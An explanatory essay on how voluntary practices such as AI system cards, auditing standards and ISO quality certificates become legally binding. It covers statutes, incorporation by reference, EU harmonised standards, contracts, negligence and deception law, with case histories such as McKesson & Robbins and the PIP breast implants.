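# How Voluntary Industry Documentation Becomes Binding AI Regulation

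## What does it mean for a voluntary practice to become binding?

When an AI company releases a new model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. Companies created system cards before any law required them. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, enacted in 2025, a developer can meet a legal duty to report certain facts about a new model by including them in its system card.

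A voluntary practice hardens when it becomes a legal duty, or when the consequences of ignoring it become so serious that it works like one. Even without a statute, a company can have little real choice, because its customers, its insurer or a court would penalize it for refusing. Law has long borrowed from industry. Accountants had their own audit standards, manufacturers had quality certificates and software sellers had security statements before officials made any of them compulsory.

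### From company habit to statute

A voluntary practice is something companies do or publish without a legal duty, either on their own or under an industry standard. Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's federal policy on private standards, defines a standard as rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and for the processes and management systems behind them. The definition excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a company's statement of AI ethics would not count as a standard, even if many competitors copied it.

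OMB uses the term "voluntary consensus standard" only for standards set by a body that is open to interested parties, keeps any single interest from dominating, treats objectors fairly, allows appeals, and decides by general agreement. A document that one company writes about its own models goes through none of these procedures.

A company can support a claim that it meets a standard with an attestation or a certification. An attestation is a signed statement, by the company or an auditor, that stated controls are in place. A certification is a third party's written confirmation that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. OMB uses "conformity assessment" for any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, including certification, testing, inspection and a supplier's own declaration. It lets agencies choose among these methods.

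Practices can be ranked by legal force. Company habit, which outsiders may never see, is at the bottom. A published company policy comes next, then codes and principles that several firms share, then consensus standards, some of which allow outsiders to certify compliance. Higher up, a contract, a court or a regulator attaches consequences to the practice. A statute is at the top. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) points out that firms have no legal duty to follow a technical standard unless domestic or international law incorporates it, though trade and reputation may give them reason to.

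Lawyers call the lower part of the scale soft law. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Much of the early soft law for AI was also too general to enforce. In *Soft law 2.0*, researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 AI programmes published by the end of 2019. Of these, 344 were recommendations or strategies, 158 were sets of principles, 60 were standards and 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. An inspector can check a dated report with named contents much more easily than a principle such as fairness, which is one reason company documents are convenient to build legislation on.

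A practice can skip stages as it becomes more binding. System cards went from a company habit to a clause in a statute within a few years. There are seven legal routes by which a practice can become more binding, and it can take more than one.

### Copying into a statute

A voluntary practice becomes binding when legislators write what leading firms already do into law, specify who must do it and attach a penalty. California did this with safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, includes a finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. The legislators said they acted because not all developers reported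 consistently or fully enough.

When legislators copy a voluntary practice into law, they can fix its substance or only its outline. California's legislators listed the topics that a framework must cover and let each company decide what to say about them. The company may later change what it says, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Legislators can borrow a duty to have a document more easily than a duty to reach a given level of safety, but a duty to have a document leaves far more for the company to decide.

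### Incorporation by reference

A regulator can also make an outside text binding by citing it in a rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) sets out the American procedure, and its regulations were still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?*. The agency first summarises the standard in its proposed rule and explains how the people affected can obtain it. At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, it asks the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, for approval. It must also put a copy of the standard on file. The final rule must identify the standard's title, date, edition and publisher, and make clear that the standard is a requirement. The Consumer Product Safety Commission used this procedure to give legal force to UL 4200A, a private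 safety standard for products that contain button or coin batteries.

Approval covers only one edition of a standard. If the standards body revises it, the old edition remains the law until the agency publishes a notice and amends the Code of Federal Regulations. A private committee therefore cannot alter legal duties on its own, but the law can fall behind the standard engineers are using.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and OMB's circular require US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-written ones, in both regulation and purchasing, unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. The impracticality exception is broad, covering a private standard that would fail to meet the agency's needs, be inadequate, or be more burdensome than another. The agency decides for itself whether a standard is impractical,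 but if it uses a government-written standard instead, it must report its reasons through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*, updated in September 2025, still presents this as current policy.

Federal agencies appear to seldom reject an available private standard in favor of their own. *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Reczek, 2025) counted 83 government-written standards in use in place of private ones in fiscal year 2024. Agencies added two that year and withdrew none. The count is a poor measure of how much technical regulation the government writes, because it excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report by another method, and because agencies need not list their own standards where no similar private one exists.

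Reczek records several cases in which the Consumer Product Safety Commission refused to adopt an industry standard as written. It went beyond the standard for bunk beds to give children more protection from entrapment, and it judged a private standard on lead in candle wicks technically unsound. For the labels on button-battery packaging, its staff assessed 14 existing standards, found that none met the requirements Congress had set, and wrote new ones, although the agency adopted another standard on button batteries in full.

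This policy gives no preference to a single company's safety document, because no consensus body wrote it. But when no consensus standard is suitable, OMB tells agencies to consider other standards, which could include such a document if it meets their needs and the market already uses it widely.

### Presumption of conformity

European product law uses a softer form of reference. EU legislators write broad requirements into a law, for example that a toy must not endanger children. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, which spells out those requirements in technical detail. Once the Commission has assessed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Under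 EU toy law, a toymaker gets this presumption by following the relevant parts of EN 71, the European toy safety standard.

An authority can rebut the presumption by showing that a particular product does not meet the law. A company can also ignore the standard and prove compliance by other means, but this is usually slower and less certain, and in some cases it requires an outside assessor the company could otherwise have avoided. The standard remains formally voluntary, though the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law.

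### Purchasing and contract terms

A large buyer can impose a practice on its suppliers without legislation. It chooses a standard, writes it into the contract and asks for an attestation or a certificate. Contract law then binds the supplier, and a false statement can bring a claim for breach or fraud. In a September 2022 memo, OMB told federal agencies that before using a producer's software, they must collect a self-attestation that the producer followed a NIST standard for secure development. A buyer can also remove such a requirement by memo, and OMB has since withdrawn this one, as Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* reports.

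Private organisations have similar leverage. Marchant suggests that business partners could require certification before dealing with an AI company, funders could attach conditions to grants, and insurers could require a risk management programme before offering liability cover, as some did for nanotechnology. These organisations don't need the power to fine a company, because although it can refuse their terms, it then goes without the deal, the grant or the cover.

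### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects or favours a company in court or before a regulator if it followed a practice named by legislators. The company invokes the rule when it faces a claim or an inspection. The rule may protect it completely or only give it a defence that it still has to prove.

California's AI act contains an example in its rules on reporting serious safety incidents. A state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are roughly equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated text, the state treats it as complying with the state's own reporting rules for as long as it does so. But after that declaration, failing to meet the federal text itself violates the California act. Federal guidance that is not binding on its own could therefore become enforceable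 against a company that opted into it.

### Negligence law

Negligence law doesn't require an official to select a practice in advance. A person who sues over harm must show, among other things, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. What other firms in the trade do is obvious evidence on that point. The classic American decision on how far such evidence goes is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

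In March 1928 the tugs Hooper and Montrose were each towing three coal barges up the coast towards New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast or something equivalent, and the evening forecast predicted worse weather. The masters of the Hooper and the Montrose heard neither forecast because the only radio sets on board were their own and did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied the sets and did not supervise them.

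The owner could point out that only one coastal line equipped its tugs with radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he held that it never sets the legal standard, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He concluded that "Courts must in the end say what is required". An adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre and no other way to learn of distant bad weather. The court held the tugs liable along with the barges, which had leaked and whose pumps had failed.

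Hand's best-known sentences go further than the case required. He also observed that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, and reasoned that a court may then say that the firms that thought radios necessary were right and the rest too slack. This narrower argument is probably more important for a young industry, because it means a precaution can count against firms that lack it even when only part of the trade has adopted it.

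The decision concerned the seaworthiness of ships under maritime law, but later courts have applied its reasoning to ordinary negligence and product liability. A federal court in Wisconsin cited it in 2023, along with an appeals court's view that even formal industry standards do not settle whether a company was negligent. An AI developer that runs the same safety tests as its competitors therefore has good evidence of care, but a court could still find it negligent. If it skips a test that they run, a plaintiff can use the omission as a first argument for negligence.

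### Deception law

Deception law can bind a company to what it wrote about itself. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. For example, no general federal statute required American websites to post a privacy policy, but many did so to reassure their customers. By 2004 almost all of the top 100 commercial sites had one, according to the FTC's *Enforcing Privacy Promises*. The agency was by then bringing cases against companies that broke the promises in their policies.

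If a company's conduct departs from a statement it has published, in a way that matters to consumers, the FTC can investigate and allege that the statement was deceptive. The case may end in a settlement with an order attached, as it did when the FTC pursued Facebook and Google over privacy promises. The order can require much more than the company originally promised. In a report to Congress, the FTC (2021) listed remedies that include deleting data and the algorithms developed with it, running a privacy and security programme, and paying for outside assessments. The company cannot rewrite an order as it can its own privacy policy, and breaking the order exposes it to civil penalties.

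The weakness of relying on deception law is that a company has to say something first, so the law encourages honesty about a practice much more reliably than it encourages the practice itself. In the same report, the FTC told Congress that it cannot bring a Section 5 case where a company has made no deceptive statement or omission and the agency cannot prove unfairness. Unfairness is hard to prove. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A cautious lawyer will conclude that a vague policy is safer than a precise one, and that having no public policy may be safer still.

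In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents and possible harm to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not accuse anyone of an offence, so it is too early to say whether the agency will treat safety documents as it treated privacy policies. California's act already contains a separate ban on large developers making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

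### Who controls the text

The seven routes differ most in who can change the wording once it has legal force.

| Route | Who can change the text afterwards | Who checks compliance | What a company loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying into a statute | The legislature, though a company may keep control of details left to it | The authority that the statute names | Fines or other penalties |
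| Incorporation by reference | The agency, by amending its rule to cite a new edition | The agency, sometimes with outside testers | The same penalties as for breaking any other part of the rule |
| Presumption of conformity | The standards bodies, with effect once the Commission publishes the new reference | The company or an outside assessor before sale, national authorities afterwards | The easy proof of compliance; it must find another |
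| Purchasing and contract terms | The buyer, in the next contract or by agreement | The buyer, often through an attestation or certificate | The sale |
| Safe harbours | The legislature, or whoever maintains the practice it named | A court or regulator, when the company claims protection | The protection, leaving it under the ordinary rules |
| Negligence law | Nobody, since there is no fixed text; trade practice and new judgments shift the standard | A judge or jury, after harm has occurred | Damages, if the missing precaution caused the harm |
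| Deception law | The company, for its future conduct, until an order binds it | The FTC or another consumer authority | Nothing if it promised nothing; otherwise it risks an order and its costs |

More than one of these routes can apply to the same failure. Suppose a company advertises a security certificate, promises in a contract to maintain it and then lets its controls lapse. After a security breach, the customer could sue under the contract, the FTC could act over the advertisement and an injured user could sue for negligence, even though no statute mentions the standard.

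### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses several of these devices under its own names. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to voluntary ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. Public officials convened that group, so the Act draws on a wider range of soft law than company practice alone.

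The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider, and an employer that uses the program is the deployer. Providers have the heavier duties, but a deployer can become a provider, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system.

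High-risk systems fall into two main groups. The first is AI in products that EU safety law already covers and that need an outside assessment, such as certain medical devices and machines. The second is AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, access to credit and policing, with exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must establish that it meets these requirements. Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity apply to these requirements.

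General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate set of rules. These models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. A model is a component of a system, such as a chatbot or a hiring program, so one product can involve two providers with different duties. The model's provider must generally document it and pass information to the companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers and reduce those dangers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises model providers. They may sign a code of practice and use it to demonstrate compliance, but it does not conclusively prove that they comply.

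## How did auditors' own standards become federal rules?

In an audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether they present the business fairly. American accountants wrote detailed instructions for audits in 1917, and in 2003 a board created by Congress turned the profession's standards into binding rules. Between those years, audits became compulsory and federal officials began to police them, but accountants kept control of the standards' wording.

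### Guidance for lenders

In the 1910s, banks lent to manufacturers and merchants based on their balance sheets. Some borrowers had an accountant certify the figures, but the amount of checking behind a certificate could vary widely. The Federal Trade Commission noticed this while investigating business conditions and asked the American Institute of Accountants, a national professional body, for a memorandum on auditing balance sheets. The institute's council approved the text, followed by the Trade Commission, and the Federal Reserve provisionally endorsed it. The accountants' memorandum became the Federal Reserve Board's *Approved Methods for the Preparation of Balance Sheet Statements* (1917).

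Many of the instructions were practical. An auditor was to examine a company's cash, its customers' promissory notes and its investments on the same day, so that a treasurer could not hide a shortage in one by borrowing from another. On other checks, the accountants deferred to the client. They called a customer's written confirmation the best proof of the debt, but made it optional, for use "if time permits and the client does not object".

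The Federal Reserve Board estimated that more than 90 per cent of certified statements rested on the company's books alone, without the auditor supervising the inventory count. It hoped to gradually teach businesses the value of a fuller audit, but reasoned that a plan for immediate use had to start from what accountants already did. The guidance was voluntary, and any pressure to follow it came from lenders. Its model balance sheet was designed to suit the Federal Reserve Banks, which might have to lend against a borrower's debts.

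### Compulsory audits, private methods

After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which covers new securities offered to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers trading in existing ones. The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An SEC official told accountants in 1947 that companies filing financial statements under these Acts generally had to have them certified. This made audits a legal duty for those companies, but Congress let accountants decide what an audit consisted of.

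The weakness of that arrangement became obvious in December 1938, when a fraud came to light at McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company. Its president had invented a trade in crude drugs, and the company reported most of the false sales as exports through an agency, W. W. Smith & Co. The agency guaranteed McKesson against up to $900,000 of losses on unpaid bills, and the agency's parent company, supposedly in Liverpool, guaranteed the agency. The auditors later testified that they had seen the agency contract, the parent's guarantee and a credit report describing the parent as financially responsible.

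According to *Case 1*, an account of the fraud, nonexistent drugs and debts from nonexistent customers made up more than 20% of the company's assets. The auditors had largely done what their profession expected, which did not include watching a stock count or writing to customers. Judge Hand had described the same problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, where a whole trade kept to a custom that was not careful enough. In February 1939, an editorial in the profession's journal said that the publicity had "shocked the accountancy profession into breathlessness".

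### The new procedures of 1939

The council of the American Institute of Accountants adopted a report on May 9, 1939, about five months after the fraud became public, and members approved a revised version in September. The institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reprints the final text. Under that text, auditors should attend the stocktaking and observe how the company did it if stock was a material part of the accounts. They should also write directly to customers whose debts made up a significant share of the company's assets. Both steps became "generally accepted" procedure wherever they were practicable and reasonable.

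The institute's committee held that the old methods had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions". It attributed the change to widespread demand and warned that it would cost businesses more. It also noted that some auditors already took both steps, usually by arrangement with the client. The fraud therefore led to no new technique. The 1917 guidance had already described letters to customers, but from 1939 an auditor needed a reason to leave them out.

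The American Institute of Accountants relied on disclosure to enforce the change. A client could still refuse the new steps, but readers of the audit report would know. If the steps were practicable and the auditor skipped them, the auditor had to disclose the omission as an exception in the report, even after finding other evidence that the figures were fair. In the institute's sample wording, the auditor writes that the omission was "upon instructions of the company".

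### A federal rule with no fixed text

The SEC held its own inquiry and published its findings in 1940 as *In the Matter of McKesson & Robbins, Inc*. It then amended Rule 2-02, which governs accountants' certificates, to require auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) lists the amendment. The institute issued a statement to its members about the revised rule in February 1941, according to the list in *Statements on Auditing Procedure*.

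Ordinary incorporation by reference ties a rule to one edition of a standard. The SEC's rule was looser. It referred to whatever auditing standards were generally accepted at the time, so the profession could change what federal law required by changing its own standards. In 1941 there was no settled list of these standards. The institute's members approved a short set of general standards only in 1948, after auditors had been declaring for seven years that they complied with generally accepted standards.

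Federal officials gained power over auditors. The SEC could bar an accountant from practising before it, and its releases record such cases from the 1940s onwards. Its staff also refused filings in which the auditor did not declare compliance with auditing standards. But the institute, later renamed the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), still wrote the rules. By 2003 its Auditing Standards Board had issued 101 numbered statements, after debating them in public meetings and publishing drafts for comment, according to a release reprinted by the AICPA (2004).

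### Congress changes the author

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had let pass. WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud. Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A PCAOB member's 2004 speech, *The First 500 Days*, described this as the end of voluntary self-regulation for auditors.

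The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five board members, and its rules take effect only with the SEC's approval. Public companies fund it through a compulsory levy. Since October 2003, American firms have had to register with the board before they can legally audit companies that report to the SEC. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It can fine auditors, suspend them or bar them from auditing public companies. In 2007 Deloitte & Touche agreed to pay $1 million in the board's first settled case against one of the four largest firms.

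Congress allowed the PCAOB to let a professional body write the standards. But the board decided almost at once to write them itself, according to the SEC Historical Society's *From the Ground Up*. Dan Goelzer, a board member, explained that it did not want to seem to be "ceding our authority to the profession" it was supposed to regulate. The AICPA's standards board still published a draft standard on internal control in March 2003, and the SEC's acting chief accountant replied that all standard-setting now had to go through the PCAOB and the SEC.

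The board still needed standards to enforce, and it had hardly begun to hire people to write them. On April 16, 2003, it adopted the AICPA's existing standards for auditing, attestation, quality control, ethics and independence as "interim" standards, and promised to review them one by one. The SEC approved them on April 25. The profession had written almost all of the text, but Congress had changed who could revise it. The SEC's order (2003) binds firms to the standards "as in existence on April 16, 2003", so any later amendment by the AICPA would have had no effect on audits of public companies.

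Some of the rules the board adopted had been only conditions of membership in a professional group. Audit firms with SEC clients could belong to a section of the AICPA that required them, among other things, to train their staff and have a second partner review each audit. The board made several of these conditions binding, but only on firms that already belonged to the section. It dropped the requirements to pay dues and submit to reviews by other firms. Under the interim standards, small firms that wanted to be excused from the second-partner review had to ask the board instead of the AICPA's peer review committee.

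The profession kept some influence at first. The AICPA owned the copyright in its standards, so the board signed a contract to publish them, and each standard carried the AICPA's copyright notice until the board amended that standard. The board's first chief auditor, Douglas Carmichael, had led standard-setting at the AICPA, and his deputy had also directed standards there. But according to the SEC Historical Society, their office wanted "specific imperatives" instead of best practices, and the board spent hundreds of hours defining words such as "must" and "should". From May 2004, audit opinions had to cite the PCAOB's standards instead of generally accepted auditing standards.

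### Interim standards, 23 years later

Goelzer said that the borrowed standards were written "in disappearing ink", but some lasted 21 years and others are still in force. The board did not replace the standards on an auditor's basic duties, such as professional scepticism and due care, until 2024, as a notice published by the SEC (2024) explains. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes the remaining standards as substantially unchanged since 2003. They include those on fraud, on illegal acts by clients and on whether a company can stay in business.

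The PCAOB's interim quality control standards cover how a firm supervises its own audits. The board will rescind them on December 15, 2026 and replace them with a new standard, QC 1000, according to its *Quality Control Standards*. The board adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 and planned to apply it from December 2025, but postponed it for a year (SEC notice, 2025).

Meanwhile, the board's leadership changed. In May 2026 the new leaders dropped nearly all the rule-writing projects they had inherited (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects*, 2026). In June they proposed removing several requirements from QC 1000, including one for the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board voted to ease the standard on September 9 (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000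 quality control standard*, 2026), and the SEC approved the amendments on November 2.

The PCAOB may remove more of the text it adopted in 2003. It plans to issue a proposal on auditor independence in early 2027, and is considering whether it still needs the interim ethics and independence standards, since they may overlap with the SEC's rules. Staff are also planning projects on fraud, illegal acts and going concern (whether a company can stay in business). The long delay in replacing the 2003 text is probably typical of rules borrowed from a profession. The board adopted the text in a few months, but each replacement has needed expert staff, public comment, SEC approval and leaders who wanted it.

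### COSO and section 404

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made a different private text nearly compulsory without anyone copying it into law. Under that section and the SEC's rules, a public company's managers must report each year on whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. Internal control means the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring one employee to approve a payment and another to record it. Congress also called for the outside auditor to report on the managers' assessment, but it did not supply the criteria needed to judge whether controls are effective.

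Ten years earlier, in 1992, a private group had published a voluntary framework for internal control. The group, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), is a joint venture of five American associations of accountants, auditors, finance executives and accounting academics. Its framework divides internal control into five parts: the organisation's general attitude to control, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring.

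In its 2003 rules on section 404, the SEC required managers to use a suitable, recognised framework from a body that had consulted the public. It said that COSO's framework qualified, but did not make it mandatory. Most companies adopted it anyway. A company that chose another framework would have had to satisfy itself and its auditor that it was suitable.

COSO, a private committee, also kept control of its text, as the AICPA had done before 2003. It issued a new edition in 2013 and announced that it would treat the 1992 edition as superseded after December 15, 2014. Companies began to move to the new edition even though the SEC had not amended its rule. COSO continued to define good controls, while the SEC and the PCAOB enforced the duty to assess them.

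Companies soon complained that the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, which set out how auditors should examine internal controls under section 404, led to excessive work and cost more than it was worth. The board replaced it with a simpler standard after three years. Board member Bill Gradison recalled that the political support the board had enjoyed after Enron turned into opposition.

Some of the best evidence on whether those complaints were fair comes from companies that were allowed to wait. The SEC let American companies delay compliance with section 404 if their publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million, and let foreign companies below $700 million delay the auditor's report. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used these cut-offs as a natural experiment. Companies just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike, so if a difference appears between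 them when only one group has to comply, the law probably caused it.

Iliev found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that managers had less room to overstate them. Compliance also imposed real costs, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. The finding is strong evidence about companies near the cut-offs in the first years of the rule, when the board's original, more demanding standard applied. It is much weaker evidence about large companies, which can spread the fixed costs of compliance over far more revenue. A company's share price also does not capture any benefit to the wider market from more reliable accounts. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest public companies from the auditor's report on internal controls, although their managers must still assess those controls.

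## How did ISO quality certificates enter product law?

Manufacturers were inviting outsiders to examine their production procedures years before section 404 made managers report on their financial controls. In 1987 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an association of national standards bodies, published ISO 9001, a standard for how a company manages quality. Certification is voluntary, but European legislators came to accept an audit of a company's quality system as one way to get a product legally onto the market. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the medical-device version of the standard into its rules.

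### What an ISO 9001 certificate covers

An ISO 9001 certificate concerns a company's procedures, and a company can earn one without anybody testing its product. It has to identify its main processes, make someone responsible for each, keep documents, measure results and correct errors. The company largely chooses how to do these things, as ISO explains in its guide to the standard. At a kettle factory, for example, an auditor checks that the factory counts how many kettles leak and that somebody acts when the number rises, but does not have to test the kettles.

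Customers naturally want to infer something about a company's kettles from its ISO 9001 certificate. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, tells them to expect an organisation that "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements". This claim about products rests on evidence about procedures. The inference is reasonable if the company keeps honest records.

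ISO writes the standard but issues no certificates. Companies hire a certification body, a private firm that audits them and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, often the only one in its country, may check that the certifier is competent and impartial. A company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, though a careful customer will give it less weight.

The first audit usually has two stages. The auditor reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then visits, interviews staff and follows a sample of records through the process. The company must correct any serious departure from the standard before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The certifier returns each year for a surveillance audit, a shorter check on part of the system, and repeats the full audit before renewing the certificate. The company chooses and pays the certifier,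 as in financial auditing.

ISO counted 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which republishes the count. The figure for 2023 was 837,978. An increase this large probably reflects which certifiers reported their data more than it reflects demand.

ISO can change what all these companies must do without legislative approval. On September 16, 2026, it launched a new edition of ISO 9001 (ISO, 2026). Certificates to the 2015 edition will be invalid after September 30, 2029, according to *ISO 9001 revision*, a guide by the certifier DNV.

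### The EU's product laws after 1985

European legislators originally tried to put technical detail into the product laws themselves. This was slow, partly because every member government had to agree. On May 7, 1985, the Council, where those governments meet, adopted a resolution supporting what became known as the New Approach, the combination of broad legal requirements and harmonised standards that toymakers now work under. The case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* credits the New Approach with contributing significantly to the EU's single market.

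Authorities still needed a way to check whether a manufacturer had met the requirements. From 1990 the Council offered a set of procedures, called modules, from which legislators could choose for each type of product. For a low-risk product, the manufacturer's own declaration might be enough. For a riskier one, the law might require a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national government. Depending on the module, the notified body examined a specimen of the product, tested batches, or approved the manufacturer's quality system and then monitored it. A manufacturer whose quality system followed the European edition of the ISO 9000 standards could presume that it was adequate.

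A standard that suppliers had used to reassure their customers thus became a way to qualify products for legal sale. Legislators had reason to favor this approach, since an assessor cannot test every item a factory makes, and a good quality system should catch faults that testing a single specimen would miss.

### From standard to CE mark

Silicone breast implants are an example of how the procedure worked under Directive 93/42, the EU's medical-device law from the 1990s until 2021. From 2003, breast implants were in the directive's highest risk class. The manufacturer first had to design an implant that met the directive's essential requirements, including the use of materials compatible with human tissue.

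The manufacturer also needed a quality system covering design, purchasing, production and final inspection. The usual standard for this is ISO 13485, which adapts ISO 9001 for medical devices and puts more weight on records, cleanliness and tracing each device. Citeline's *EU Court Judgment Challenges Status of Standards* describes the European edition, EN ISO 13485, as one of two critical harmonised standards for the industry. A manufacturer that followed EN ISO 13485 gained the presumption of conformity for its quality system.

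Next, the manufacturer chose a notified body and sent it its quality-system documents and a dossier on the implant's design. The notified body audited the factory, examined the dossier and, if satisfied, issued certificates under the directive. A voluntary ISO 13485 certificate was legally separate and could not replace them, although a manufacturer could get both kinds from the same firm.

The manufacturer then signed a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product, with the notified body's identification number beside it. The implant could now be sold throughout the EU without approval from any government agency. Afterwards, the notified body had to inspect the manufacturer periodically. The directive allowed it to visit unannounced and have products tested, but did not require it to do either routinely.

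### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, went through this procedure with the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants, though not every implant contained the industrial gel.

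TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always with advance notice, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment, *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested during that period. Its task was to assess the quality system and the design dossier, and a dossier can describe an approved gel even when the factory uses a different one.

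Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body.

The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records, according to the press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from one that failed in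 its duties.

The same certifier's work therefore had different legal consequences in different countries. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts rejected such claims. Schmitt lost her case in Germany in June 2017. The French litigation continued through several appeals, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

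The weakness resembled the one at McKesson & Robbins in 1938, where auditors had accepted documents about drugs that did not exist. Checking procedures is a poor defence against a company that falsifies the evidence, particularly if it knows when the inspector is coming. EU legislators responded as the accountants had, by making some optional checks compulsory. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, notified bodies must audit these manufacturers at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, they must also test a sample of devices or check that the sample matches the approved design.

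### Do certified companies perform better?

PIP was a case of fraud, so it is a poor guide to what certification does for an ordinary company. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

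Matching makes the comparison fairer but cannot remove every difference between the two groups. A well-run company with ambitious managers may be more likely both to seek certification and to grow. Some customers also buy only from certified suppliers, so the certificate could have caused growth without improving the work. The injury figures matter more to a regulator because they measure harm instead of commercial success, and the effect on injuries was small.

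Other research also tends to find commercial benefits. *The effects of adopting internationals standards*, a World Bank review, cites several studies that link ISO certification to higher sales, including one of publicly traded companies and one of small and medium Spanish food businesses. But legislators who rely on quality systems in product law want safer products, and higher sales are very weak evidence of safety.

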